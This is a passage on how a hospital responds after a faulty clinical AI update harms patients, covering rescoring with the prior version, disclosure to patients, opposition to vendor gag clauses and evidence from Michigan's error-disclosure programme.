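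The hospital should also look for other patients harmed by the update. The analyst can use the old version to rescore everyone who was an inpatient from Thursday night onwards, and a clinician can read the charts of those who would have had an alert. The hospital should tell patients who were harmed, even if they suspected nothing. If a doctor corrected a wrong draft before anyone acted on it, an incident report is enough.

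The AMA's 2019 policy criticises "gag clauses", contract terms that forbid customers to discuss flaws or patient harm. The policy would make anyone who enforces such a clause liable for the resulting harm. A hospital should refuse any clause that could prevent it from telling patients, regulators or other hospitals about a fault.

The available evidence suggests that openness about errors does not lead to more lawsuits, although administrators may fear that it will. The University of Michigan's health system began disclosing errors and offering compensation when its own investigation found it at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. They compared two periods without a control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop. None of those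 cases involved modern AI. When AI is involved, a hospital may need months to learn from the developer what went wrong, and the family will need regular updates in the meantime.
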